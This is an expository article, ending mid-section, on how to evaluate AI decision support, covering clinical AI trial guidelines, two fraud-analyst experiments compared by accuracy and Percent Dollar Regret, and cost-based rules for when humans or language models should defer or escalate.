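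MASAI also changed both the number of readers and the help they received. It therefore can't show whether a single radiologist without AI would have done as well on the low-risk scans, or how much the detection help added. Researchers need those answers to improve the software, but a hospital can choose between the two processes without them.

### The clinical guidelines

Medical researchers already have guidelines for AI trials, organised by stage. Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, present SPIRIT-AI, which covers the plan written before a trial. CONSORT-AI, which covers the report written afterwards, comes from Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers small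 early studies in live clinical use, before any large trial. (Microsoft's 2019 *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* sounds similar but is about designing products, not studies.)

CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the general checklist for randomised trials. Researchers must report which version of the algorithm they used and whether it changed during the trial. They must also report any analysis of the AI's errors, or explain why they did none. The most relevant item here requires them to report what people did with the output. If software gives the probability of skin cancer, for example, researchers should state what probability led doctors to remove the lesion, and whether doctors departed from the plan. Liu and colleagues left out systems that keep learning during use because they knew of none in healthcare.

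The general checklists have been updated since then, so CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI supplement the previous editions. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* has 30 items, including a new section on open science, and the University of Oxford describes a matching SPIRIT 2025 with 34. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* reviews 65 trials and finds that the median trial met 90% of the CONSORT-AI requirements, but many reports omitted the algorithm version and only 10 mentioned using the guideline.

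In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) published its own advice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. NAAIMES is a network of governments with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The document covers automatic tests of a model by itself. It excludes human uplift studies and refers readers to guidance from the research organisation RAND.

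| Guideline | All the options people really have? | An operational metric? | An AI-only arm? | A record of how people used the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | No | Partly: practical importance and costs | No | Yes: logs of AI use |
| SPIRIT-AI | Partly: the planned workflow | No | No | Planned use only |
| CONSORT-AI | Partly: the decisions that follow from the output | No | No | Yes, including departures from the plan |
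| DECIDE-AI | Partly: current practice and the care pathway | No | No: any comparison group is optional | Yes, including disagreement with the AI |
| NAAIMES | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |

The clinical guidelines are mainly about what to disclose, so they leave the choice of outcome and comparison largely to the researcher. This is reasonable for documents that must cover everything from skin lesions to intensive care, but it means a study can be fully reported and still be poorly designed.

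None of these guidelines requires an AI-only arm, though researchers can often add one with little extra work. On the fraud desk, they could run the model on the same past transactions and apply a fixed cut-off to its scores, without taking any of the analysts' time. This would show whether the analysts improve on the AI or merely move closer to it. The comparison makes less sense in Hong and colleagues' laboratory, where a language model couldn't handle the cells itself.

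A missing option is harder to correct afterwards. A researcher could randomise fraud analysts properly, keep the model version constant, log every click and publish all the data, and so satisfy most of Kelly and colleagues' guidelines, but still let the analysts only approve or decline.

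## Does a metric built on the real options change the verdict? Two studies of the same fraud analysts

Amarasinghe and colleagues restored the option to escalate cases and measured the money lost through wrong decisions. They call their conclusion "drastically different" from that of the first study, by Jesus and colleagues, but neither study showed a significant gain in correct decisions when analysts saw explanations as well as the fraud score. The results conflict more sharply on the score itself, since analysts who saw it were less accurate in the first study and more accurate in the second.

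### The first study

Jesus and colleagues ran the three stages of XAI Test on 1,300 transactions from the merchant's review band, about half of them fraudulent.

| What analysts saw | Transactions | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Seconds per decision | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 | 0.41 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 | −0.02 |
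| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 | 0.53 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 | 0.30 |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 | 0.15 |

With the score, the analysts were 25% faster (p < 0.01) but their accuracy was 11 points lower, a drop significant only at the study's lenient 10% level (p = 0.08). They were right on 51% of the batch, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They also agreed with each other no more than chance would predict, though this estimate is rough because only about 25 transactions in the arm went to all three analysts. Jesus and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have fallen because the transactions in the batch lie near the model's decision threshold, where the model is least certain.

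With explanations, accuracy was between 5.5 and 8.7 points higher than with the score alone. Jesus and colleagues list this improvement among their main findings but also report that it wasn't statistically significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues nevertheless write that the first study found a statistically significant increase in accuracy due to explanations.

A rough calculation from the published rates gives a p-value of about 0.06 for SHAP, which had the largest gain. That is above the 0.033 threshold that the Holm-Bonferroni correction sets for the smallest of three p-values. Jesus and colleagues had chosen sample sizes to detect a difference of 15 points, about twice the gains they saw. The explanations may have helped, but these data don't establish that they did.

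Even the first study offered little support for explanations. Accuracy was highest when analysts saw no model output, and Jesus and colleagues warn against adopting popular explanation methods blindly. The analysts rated LIME lower than the other two methods for helping them decide faster (p < 0.01 in both comparisons), and it was the slowest of the three.

### What changed in the second study

| | First study | Second study |
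|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud | About 50% | About 15%, the actual rate |
| Options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate |
| Main measures | Accuracy, recall, false positive rate and time | Percent Dollar Regret and time |
| Arms | Data, score and three explanation methods | The same five, plus random and irrelevant explanations |
| Transactions per arm | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Questions after each decision | About the explanation, in explanation arms only | About confidence and information, in every arm |
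| Interviews afterwards | None | All three analysts |

The second study is closer to the analysts' real job. For this reason, *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), which tests whether simulated users can stand in for real ones, uses it rather than the first study as the point of comparison. But so much changed between the two studies that a difference in their results could have many causes. One could be experience, since all three analysts had already taken part in the first experiment.

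### Deriving Percent Dollar Regret

Percent Dollar Regret (PDR) is the share of possible revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions. It depends on the size of each transaction, *v*, and on four other values:

- λ = 3 is the customer's expected future spending, as a multiple of the current sale.
- β = 0.5 is the probability of losing the current sale after wrongly declining it. The customer may simply pay with another card.
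- δ = 0.1 is the probability that a wrongly declined customer never comes back.
- α = −3 is the value of an approved fraud, as a multiple of the sale. It covers the lost goods, the card processor's charges, and the risk of penalties and further fraud.

For a $100 transaction, the four possible results are as follows.

| Decision | Value to the merchant | Loss compared with the right decision |
|---|---|---|
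| Approve an honest sale | (1 + λ) × $100 = $400 | $0 |
| Decline an honest sale | [(1 − β) + (1 − δ)λ] × $100 = $320 | $80 |
| Decline a fraud | $0 | $0 |
| Approve a fraud | α × $100 = −$300 | $300 |

A wrongly declined sale therefore costs β + δλ = 0.8 times its value, and an approved fraud costs three times its value. Adding up the losses and dividing by the revenue from perfect decisions gives

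PDR = [Σ (β + δλ)*v* over declined honest sales + Σ (−α)*v* over approved frauds] ÷ Σ (1 + λ)*v* over all honest sales

The published formula has α where this one has −α. Because α is negative, every missed fraud would reduce the regret under the published formula. The error must be in the printed formula and not in the calculation, because the published results fit only the corrected version.

PDR can rank two analysts in the opposite order from accuracy. Suppose each analyst reviews 100 transactions of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. Perfect decisions would be worth 85 × $400 = $34,000.

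| | Cautious analyst | Lenient analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Honest sales declined | 20 | 5 |
| Frauds approved | 5 | 12 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 83% |
| Loss | $1,600 + $1,500 = $3,100 | $400 + $3,600 = $4,000 |
| PDR | 9.1% | 11.8% |

The lenient analyst makes eight fewer mistakes but costs the merchant $900 more.

Suppose the cautious analyst escalates six of the transactions they would have got wrong, four honest sales and two frauds. Amarasinghe and colleagues assume that the senior analyst always decides correctly, so the loss falls to $2,180 and PDR to 6.4%. They also add 600 seconds of decision time for each escalation, an average of 36 seconds across all 100 transactions. PDR doesn't include this time, so an analyst who escalated everything would have a PDR of zero while using nearly 17 hours of a senior colleague's time. PDR therefore makes sense only alongside the time figures.

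### The score improved accuracy but not PDR

| What analysts saw | PDR | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Approved | Declined | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 30.7% | 71.7% | 22.4% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 42.0% | 80.8% | 17.0% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 38.4% | 83.1% | 13.7% | 3.2% |
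| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 37.0% | 81.7% | 15.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 43.3% | 85.2% | 12.2% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 42.0% | 85.5% | 13.3% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 36.5% | 85.8% | 12.6% | 1.6% |

With the score, accuracy rose by 5.6 points (p = 0.03), but PDR fell by only 0.6 points, which wasn't significant, so here the choice of metric did change the verdict. The analysts declined fewer honest customers, a cheaper error than missing fraud, and caught about the same share of fraud as before.

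The score may still have saved money. If every transaction had been the same size, the published error rates would imply a fall in PDR from about 10.5% to 9.1%. Real transactions vary in size, so a few large ones can shift the result. The LIME arm had the highest accuracy and the highest PDR. With equal-sized transactions, its PDR would have been about 9.7% instead of 11.6%, so the errors in that arm probably involved unusually large sums.

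Free escalation may also have hidden some of the score's benefit. Analysts escalated 5.9% of transactions without the score and 2.2% with it. In the extreme case, if all of these were average-sized frauds that analysts would otherwise have approved, escalation would have lowered PDR by about 5.2 points in the data-only arm and 1.9 points in the score arm. The true effects were surely smaller. Still, analysts with the score decided more transactions themselves, and PDR doesn't count the senior colleague's time this saved.

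Accuracy is a poor guide here for a different reason. Approving every transaction would be about 85% accurate, which is higher than the analysts' accuracy in any arm. But if all transactions were the same size, it would give a PDR of about 13%, which is worse than in any arm.

Explanations did not significantly improve PDR, accuracy, recall, false positive rate or escalation rate over the score alone. Recall was 9 to 11 points lower with each of the three methods, but that is a difference of seven or eight frauds out of roughly 75 per arm, and it wasn't significant. The lack of a benefit is consistent with a large meta-analysis, cited by Guo and colleagues, in which explanations did not significantly improve people's decisions.

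### Where the time went

The clearest effects in the second study were on speed. Average decision time fell by 28 seconds with the score (p = 0.0001). Decisions took 16 seconds longer on average with TreeSHAP than with the score alone (p = 0.01), and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03). These results held when Amarasinghe and colleagues used regressions to control for transaction value and differences between the three analysts.

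The times include the 600-second penalty for each escalation as well as the time the analysts spent. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2023), a longer preprint of the study, lists the penalty among the values used to calculate decision time. Multiplying the escalation rate by 600 gives the number of seconds the penalty adds to each average, and the rest is the analysts' own time.

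| What analysts saw | Published average (seconds) | Due to escalation | Analysts' own time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 79.2 | 35.4 | 43.8 |
| Data and score | 51.3 | 13.2 | 38.1 |
| With TreeSHAP | 67.3 | 19.2 | 48.1 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 65.6 | 16.8 | 48.8 |
| With LIME | 57.7 | 15.6 | 42.1 |
| With random features | 56.3 | 7.2 | 49.1 |
| With irrelevant features | 62.2 | 9.6 | 52.6 |

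Fewer escalations accounted for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved with the score. The analysts themselves were only about six seconds faster, or 13%, compared with 25% in the first study. With TreeSHAP, about six of the 16 extra seconds came from more escalations and about ten from the analysts' own work.

It makes sense to count a senior colleague's time, but the size of the effect then depends heavily on the 600 seconds, an estimate based on conversations with the analysts. The score would save about six seconds per transaction if an escalation took no extra time, and about 72 seconds if it took half an hour.

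Amarasinghe and colleagues varied the penalty between zero and 1,800 seconds in a sensitivity analysis, but the result they report is about PDR, which doesn't include the penalty. We also can't tell from the p-values for the published times whether the analysts' own time changed significantly, because a single escalation adds as much time as an analyst spends on about 15 ordinary transactions, and a few escalations can therefore shift a study arm's average time.

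### Random and irrelevant explanations

The second study had two placebo arms. In the random arm, analysts saw features picked at random from the model's inputs. In the irrelevant arm, they saw facts unrelated to fraud, such as the number of cents in the price or whether the amount contained a 4. The computer chose six of these for each transaction and coloured them red or green at random.

PDR was 9.0% with random features and 9.7% with irrelevant ones, no worse than with the real explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the confusion-matrix results as similar too, but recall in the irrelevant arm was 29.9%, well below the 49.3% that analysts achieved with the score alone. At those rates, analysts would have caught 22 of about 75 frauds with irrelevant features, compared with 37 with the score alone.

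The placebos are more informative about the delay. The analysts themselves spent more time in every arm with a list than with the score alone, and the most time with the irrelevant list. Much of the slowdown may therefore come from reading six more lines, whatever they contain. One analyst reported double-checking the explanations, while another stopped using them when they didn't make sense and found that faster.

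The order of the arms makes all of this less certain. Analysts saw the data alone first, then the score, then the explanation arms, starting with TreeSHAP and ending with the placebos. The share of transactions they approved rose from 72% in the first arm to about 86% in the last two. They may have been responding to what was on the screen or become more inclined to approve as the experiment went on. The same problem affects the comparison between the data-only and score arms.

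Amarasinghe and colleagues use the order of the arms to explain why decisions took longer with TreeSHAP than with random features (p = 0.08). They suggest that by the end, analysts had learned to ignore unhelpful explanations. But the whole 11-second gap came from escalation, which was less common in the random arm. The analysts' own time was about the same in both arms (48 and 49 seconds), so they had become less likely to ask for help but no faster at reviewing transactions.

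### More confident, but no more accurate

After every decision, the analysts rated their confidence and the quality of their information from 1 to 5.

| What analysts saw | "Sure" of the decision (5 out of 5) | Good information (4 or 5 out of 5) | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12% | 43% | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 24% | 54% | 8.9% |
| With TreeSHAP | 27% | 64% | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 33% | 60% | 10.0% |
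| With LIME | 36% | 68% | 11.6% |

The analysts were significantly more confident with LIME and TreeInterpreter than with the score alone. They were most confident in the LIME arm, where the merchant lost the most money, although the differences in PDR weren't significant. A researcher who relied on these ratings would have recommended LIME, which the same analysts had rated worst for speed in the first study. The questions were different, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but neither set of ratings identified a method that improved decisions.

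Confidence also tended to rise as the experiment went on, so some of the increase may come from practice. Practice can't explain all of it, because confidence fell back to about the level of the score-only arm when the placebos appeared. The analysts rated their information lower in the placebo arms than in the data-only arm, even though they had all the same data plus the score, so they could evidently tell a sensible list from a silly one. This made no visible difference to what they did, and they escalated less in the placebo arms than in any other.

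A more direct test would check whether the analysts were right more often on the transactions they felt sure about. Extra confidence is harmless, and even useful, when the decisions are correct.

### Why the studies disagree

The new metric can't be the main reason. The first study's results can be reweighted to a 15% fraud rate and rescored with PDR, treating all transactions as the same size.

| First study | Accuracy at 50% fraud | PDR at 50% fraud | Accuracy at 15% fraud | PDR at 15% fraud |
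|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 51.2% | 77.0% | 11.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 60.2% | 72.1% | 13.8% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 56.7% | 80.5% | 11.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 58.4% | 78.1% | 12.4% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 54.1% | 79.5% | 11.5% |

At 50% fraud, PDR ranks the five arms in the same order as accuracy. The score-only arm comes last in all four columns, so explanations look helpful by comparison whichever metric and fraud rate the researcher uses. In the second study, explanations showed no significant benefit on either metric, so something other than the choice of metric must explain why the two studies' results differ.

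Escalation doesn't explain much of the difference in accuracy either. The published accuracy figures appear to count escalated transactions as correct. If the analysts had been forced to decide these transactions themselves, and had got all of them right with the data alone and all of them wrong with the score, accuracy would still have been about three points higher with the score. By the same kind of calculation, no explanation method could have beaten the score alone by more than about three points, compared with gains of 5.5 to 8.7 points in the first study. These calculations assume that the escalate button didn't affect how analysts handled the other transactions. They might have worked more carefully if they had known that they couldn't pass anything on.

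The base rate probably did affect the results, partly through the analysts' expectations. They approved 75% to 82% of transactions in the first study, where half were fraudulent, and 72% to 85% in the same five arms of the second, where 15% were. They seem to have expected the usual amount of fraud in the first study, and Amarasinghe and colleagues also suspect that this made them do worse. Anyone who declines 22% of a batch that is half fraud can catch at most 44% of the fraud, so the first study was almost bound to show poor recall.

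This still doesn't explain why the analysts in the first study did so badly with the score. In the score arm, they were only 1.3 times as likely to decline a fraud as an honest sale. The ratio was between 2.0 and 2.7 in that study's other arms, and 4.1 in the second study's score arm. The conflict between the studies therefore comes largely from one arm of 200 transactions. If the analysts were unlucky in that arm, or needed time to get used to working with the score in an experiment, the first study overstates both the harm from the score and the benefit of explanations.

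When analysts had the score, their accuracy fell by 11 points in the first study and rose by 5.6 points in the second. At a 15% fraud rate, the first study's drop would be about five points, leaving a gap of about ten points between the two effects. Chance alone could explain this gap, but sampling error would produce one that large only about one time in 20. Practice, the order of the arms and the analysts' expectations about fraud could all have contributed, and neither study can separate their effects.

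### Did the analysts know what they were aiming for?

Hullman and colleagues would ask whether the analysts had enough information to work out the best decision. The second study does better than the first in one respect. It kept the actual fraud rate, so the analysts' everyday experience gave them roughly the right starting point.

But Amarasinghe and colleagues chose the values in the scoring rule, PDR, after the experiment, using transaction data and conversations with the analysts. Customers had returned an average of 2.3 times within a year, which the researchers rounded up to a λ of 3 to cover later years. The analysts supplied the penalty for missed fraud and the low chance of losing a customer. The researchers couldn't tell from the data how often a declined customer completes the purchase another way, so they assumed a 50% chance.

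The analysts therefore couldn't have known this rule while they were working, and it changes what they should have done. Under the published values, declining is better than approving whenever the chance of fraud is above 0.8 ÷ 3.8, or about 21%, but an analyst trying to get the most answers right should decline only when it is above 50%.

In the interviews, the analysts said they had tried to be as fast and precise as possible, and had treated the transactions as they would a client's. They also said that in their normal work managers often tell them what to prioritise. The goal may depend on the client, the value of the transactions or the time of year, such as the rush around Black Friday. Amarasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that no single set of values could capture all these differences.

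So the study can't show that the analysts made poor use of the explanations, or that a PDR of 8.9% reflects poor judgement. It also leaves open whether explanations would help analysts who knew that missing a fraud costs nearly four times as much as blocking an honest sale of the same size. They might use the list to search for fraud rather than to confirm that a transaction looks normal.

The late choice of values does less harm to the comparison between arms. A merchant can reasonably ask how its losses change when analysts who work as they do now get an extra list on the screen, whether or not those analysts know the exact cost of each error. The more obvious worry is that the researchers could have picked values that produced the result they wanted, so they recalculated PDR for every combination of five values of α and four each of β, δ and λ. The cost of a missed fraud ranged from 0.6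 to 20 times that of a wrongly declined sale across these 320 combinations, and none of them produced a significant difference between arms. The samples could still have been too small to reveal a modest effect.

### A design that would separate the causes

Researchers can isolate the effect of the metric without adding study arms. If they score the same decisions by both accuracy and PDR, as Amarasinghe and colleagues did, any disagreement must come from the scoring. They should set the values beforehand and report results with both equal and actual transaction sizes, to show how much the results depend on a few large transactions.

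People can also change their behaviour once they know the metric, and testing that does require an experiment. Researchers could explain the cost of each error before some blocks of transactions and tell the analysts to maximise accuracy before others. If explanations lowered PDR only when analysts knew the costs, the second study's result would be partly due to its goal being unstated.

To isolate the effect of the escalation option, researchers would switch the escalation button on or off at random and keep everything else the same. The smallest useful version of this experiment has four conditions.

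| | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | A | B |
| Score and explanation | C | D |

Measured in PDR, the explanation's benefit is A − C without escalation and B − D with it. The difference, (B − D) − (A − C), is how much the option to escalate adds to that benefit. If PDR were 10% in A and C, 9% in B and 8% in D, the explanation would reduce PDR by one percentage point for analysts who could escalate and not at all for those who had to decide alone, so an experiment with only the left-hand column would miss the benefit.

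The fraud rate should stay at 15% in all four conditions. Each analyst should work through short blocks of every condition in a different random order, so that practice and fatigue don't build up in one condition. Blocks would also be less confusing than a button that appears and disappears between transactions. Senior analysts should actually review the escalated transactions, or at least a random sample of them, and the researchers should record how long they take and how often they are right. These measurements would replace the assumption that senior analysts take ten minutes and are always right.

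To find out why the score had opposite effects in the two studies, researchers could show the three analysts transaction data with and without the score, at fraud rates of 15% and 50%. With 500 transactions in each of these four conditions and about 45 seconds per decision, the experiment would take each analyst a little over eight hours. The second study used 3,500 transactions, which would be enough for 875 per condition.

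*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a medical experiment of this kind on a different option, in which the AI could withhold its prediction when showing it might mislead the clinician. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to this AI or one that always gave a prediction, and compared both with decisions made without AI. The two AIs differed only in this option, so the researchers could attribute any difference in results to it. Withholding predictions reduced the overall harm from bad advice but led clinicians to miss more positive cases.

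## How deferral should be priced and scored

Percent Dollar Regret, the measure of lost revenue in the second fraud study, did not include a cost for escalating a transaction. The researchers could instead have counted escalations as errors or assigned them a cost.

### Three scores for the same cases

Suppose two AI systems each process 100 transactions and can defer any of them to a person who is always right.

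| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Decided correctly | 85 | 57 |
| Decided wrongly | 10 | 3 |
| Deferred | 5 | 40 |
| Score if deferral counts as correct | 90% | 97% |
| Score if deferral counts as an error | 85% | 57% |
| Cost if an error costs $80 and a deferral $10 | $850 | $640 |
| Cost if an error costs $30 and a deferral $10 | $350 | $490 |

System B makes seven fewer errors but defers 35 more cases, so it is cheaper only if an error costs more than five deferrals. One percentage score counts deferral as correct, which makes it free, and the other counts it as an error, which makes it as expensive as a wrong decision. Neither cost is realistic on the fraud desk, where ten minutes of a senior analyst's time costs something but usually less than a missed fraud. Leaving out the deferred cases would give System A 89% and System B 95%, but a system could then score 100% by deciding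 one easy case correctly and deferring the rest.

Some tests of language models score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists mathematics benchmarks, such as Omni-MATH, that give it no credit. On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". The paper proposes stating a confidence target in the instructions, such as answering only when more than 75% sure. For a target of *t*, following the instruction is the best policy if a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. At 75% the penalty is three points, so a model that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6 points by answering. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports training a single model to answer or abstain according to whatever target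 the user states.

### Giving credit for deferral

*Deference-Aware Evaluation for Human-in-the-Loop AI Systems*, listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, counts "appropriate deferral" as correct and only confident wrong answers as true failures. Six leading models screened 2,729 studies from five systematic-review datasets. The model that ranked first under standard scoring, which prioritized recall, was among the weakest once confident errors counted. It achieved high recall by confidently including too many studies, and it rarely deferred. Under the new scoring, the best-calibrated model (whose confidence best matched how often it was right) came first on every measure at every confidence threshold tested.

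This is useful to someone who can check the uncertain studies, because they need to know whether a model's mistakes come with a warning. But the framework's abstract describes no penalty for deferring. A system that deferred all 2,729 studies would make no confident errors and could score 100% without saving anyone any work. The word "appropriate" might rule this out, but deciding when deferral is appropriate also requires setting a penalty for it. Trying many confidence thresholds doesn't solve the problem, since a model that is never confident would score well at all of them.

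The framework also uses the gap between its score and the standard one as a diagnostic. If the standard score is based on the model's best guess on every study, the gap shows how many deferred answers would have been wrong, but not how many deferrals were needless because the model would have been right.

The cost of deferral may matter little in evidence screening, because a person can check an abstract quickly and a missing study can distort a review. When checking is expensive, researchers should report the deferral rate beside the score and calculate the total cost at several prices per deferral.

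### The threshold rule

A decision-maker should defer when even the best immediate action has a higher expected cost than deferral:

defer if min over *a* of E[cost of *a*] > cost of deferral

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out this trade-off for pattern-recognition systems that could reject a case instead of classifying it. The simplest version assumes that all errors cost the same and that whoever receives the case is always right. If the decision-maker has a probability *p* of being right, acting costs (1 − *p*) × error cost on average. Deferral is cheaper when

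*p* < 1 − (labour cost ÷ error cost)

If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%.

On the fraud desk, declining an honest $100 sale costs $80 and approving a fraudulent one costs $300, under the values that Amarasinghe and colleagues used. Suppose a review costs $10, which is ten minutes at $60 an hour, and let *q* be the chance of fraud. Approving costs $300 × *q* on average, which exceeds $10 when *q* is above 3.3%. Declining costs $80 × (1 − *q*) on average, which exceeds $10 when *q* is below 87.5%. The analyst should therefore escalate when *q* is between 3.3% and 87.5%.

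For a $10 sale, declining a legitimate purchase costs $8 and approving a fraudulent one costs $30. The hardest case is a 21% chance of fraud, where approving and declining both cost about $6.30 on average. That is less than the cost of the review, so the analyst should never escalate a $10 sale.

| Sale | Approve if the chance of fraud is below | Escalate | Decline if it is above |
|---|---|---|---|
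| $10 | 21% | never | 21% |
| $20 | 16.7% | from 16.7% to 37.5% | 37.5% |
| $100 | 3.3% | from 3.3% to 87.5% | 87.5% |
| $1,000 | 0.3% | from 0.3% to 98.75% | 98.75% |

By this standard, the analysts in the second fraud study escalated very little. When they had the score, they approved about 404 transactions, of which about 38 were fraudulent, and escalated 2.2%. If every sale had been worth $100, the approvals would have cost an average of $28 each, nearly three times the price of a review. The analysts hadn't seen these costs, so their low escalation rate doesn't show poor judgement. They may also have known that senior colleagues had little time.

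### Where language models set the threshold

An AI agent that can ask a person for help must choose each time whether to act or ask. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight language models on recorded human decisions. In the four main tasks, the models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. A fifth task, about ethical dilemmas for self-driving cars, served as a robustness check.

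Each model first made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. In most runs, it also saw a hint from a simple statistical model, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers varied the accuracy stated in the hint to see how sure a model had to be before it acted. They fitted a line to the results and defined a model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. The last column below applies the threshold rule in reverse.

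| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, in escalations, that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were certain to be right. The other thresholds aren't wrong in themselves, because the researchers hadn't yet told the models how to weigh errors against escalations. But the variation matters to a company that replaces one model with another. Even GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, which come from the same family, have thresholds 38 points apart. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*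 (2026), Gemma 27B had a threshold lower than any of these. When it wasn't told what threshold to use, it tended to answer unless its confidence was below about 39%.

A model also needs an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right. If it overestimates its accuracy by ten points and applies a 75% threshold, it will act whenever its actual accuracy is above 65%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hints and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The model was overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on toxic comments. The inference is indirect, since it assumes that removing the hints changes only the model's estimate of its accuracy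 and not its threshold for escalating.

The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, and let them reason at greater length. The table shows how often the models' choices matched the threshold rule.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

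Stating the costs by itself improved GPT-5-mini by 11 points but had little or no effect on Qwen3.5-9B. This partly contradicts DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who write that it has no effect.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked best. Qwen3.5-9B learned from worked answers that took the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio, and compared the result with the cost of escalating. It then followed the rule almost perfectly, even on film preferences, which the examples didn't cover. But the training hadn't taught it to judge when it was likely to be wrong. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with that. Its score fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as an escalation.

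### When the expert can be wrong

If the senior analyst makes mistakes, the cost of deferral includes them. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, use a formula that translates to the fraud desk as follows, where *r* is the senior analyst's accuracy:

cost of deferral = review cost + (1 − *r*) × [*q* × cost of a missed fraud + (1 − *q*) × cost of a blocked sale]

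For a $100 sale and a $10 review, the range in which escalation pays shrinks quickly.

| Senior analyst's accuracy | Escalate if the chance of fraud is |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.3% to 87.5% |
| 95% | 4.8% to 72.5% |
| 80% | 10.2% to 43.5% |
| Below about 58% | never |

The formula assumes that the senior analyst is equally accurate on every transaction. But the transactions that junior analysts escalate are probably harder than average, so the senior analyst's overall accuracy could be misleading.

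Yu and colleagues tested their version on a model that predicts from weather and river-flow data whether the Columbia River is above 18°C, which can harm salmon. They counted missing a warm day as 100 times as bad as having to review a day, and a false alarm as three times as bad, and they simulated the reviewer. The model alone was right on 92.7% of days. A reviewer who was right 95% of the time raised this to 93.6%, and one who was right 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%. To raise accuracy, the reviewer had to be right more than about 93% of the time, which was the model's own accuracy on the days it deferred. Because missing a warm day counted so heavily, the model deferred many days that it would have got right.

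When the reviewer was only 70% accurate, a rule that allowed for this had losses equivalent to 1.56 reviews a day, compared with 1.99 for a rule that assumed a perfect reviewer. Without a reviewer, the model's losses were only 0.60 once its alarm threshold was adjusted for the unequal losses from different errors.

The rule did worse because it compared review with acting on the model's more likely prediction, rather than with the immediate action that had the lowest expected loss. On a day with a 10% chance of warm water, treating the water as safe has an expected loss of 10, while review has an expected loss of 4.8, including the reviewer's mistakes, so the rule defers. Raising the alarm immediately would have an expected loss of only 2.7. Researchers who evaluate deferral should therefore compare it with a system that already accounts for the losses from errors. Otherwise, they will credit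 the reviewer with improvements that a better cut-off could have produced.

A more complex estimate of risk didn't necessarily help either. Yu and colleagues built one from six kinds of signal, including disagreement between models. It was slightly better than the model's confidence at ranking predictions by how likely they were to be wrong. But with a perfect reviewer, using it resulted in a cost of 0.57 a day, compared with 0.42 for Chow's rule.

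### When experts are scarce

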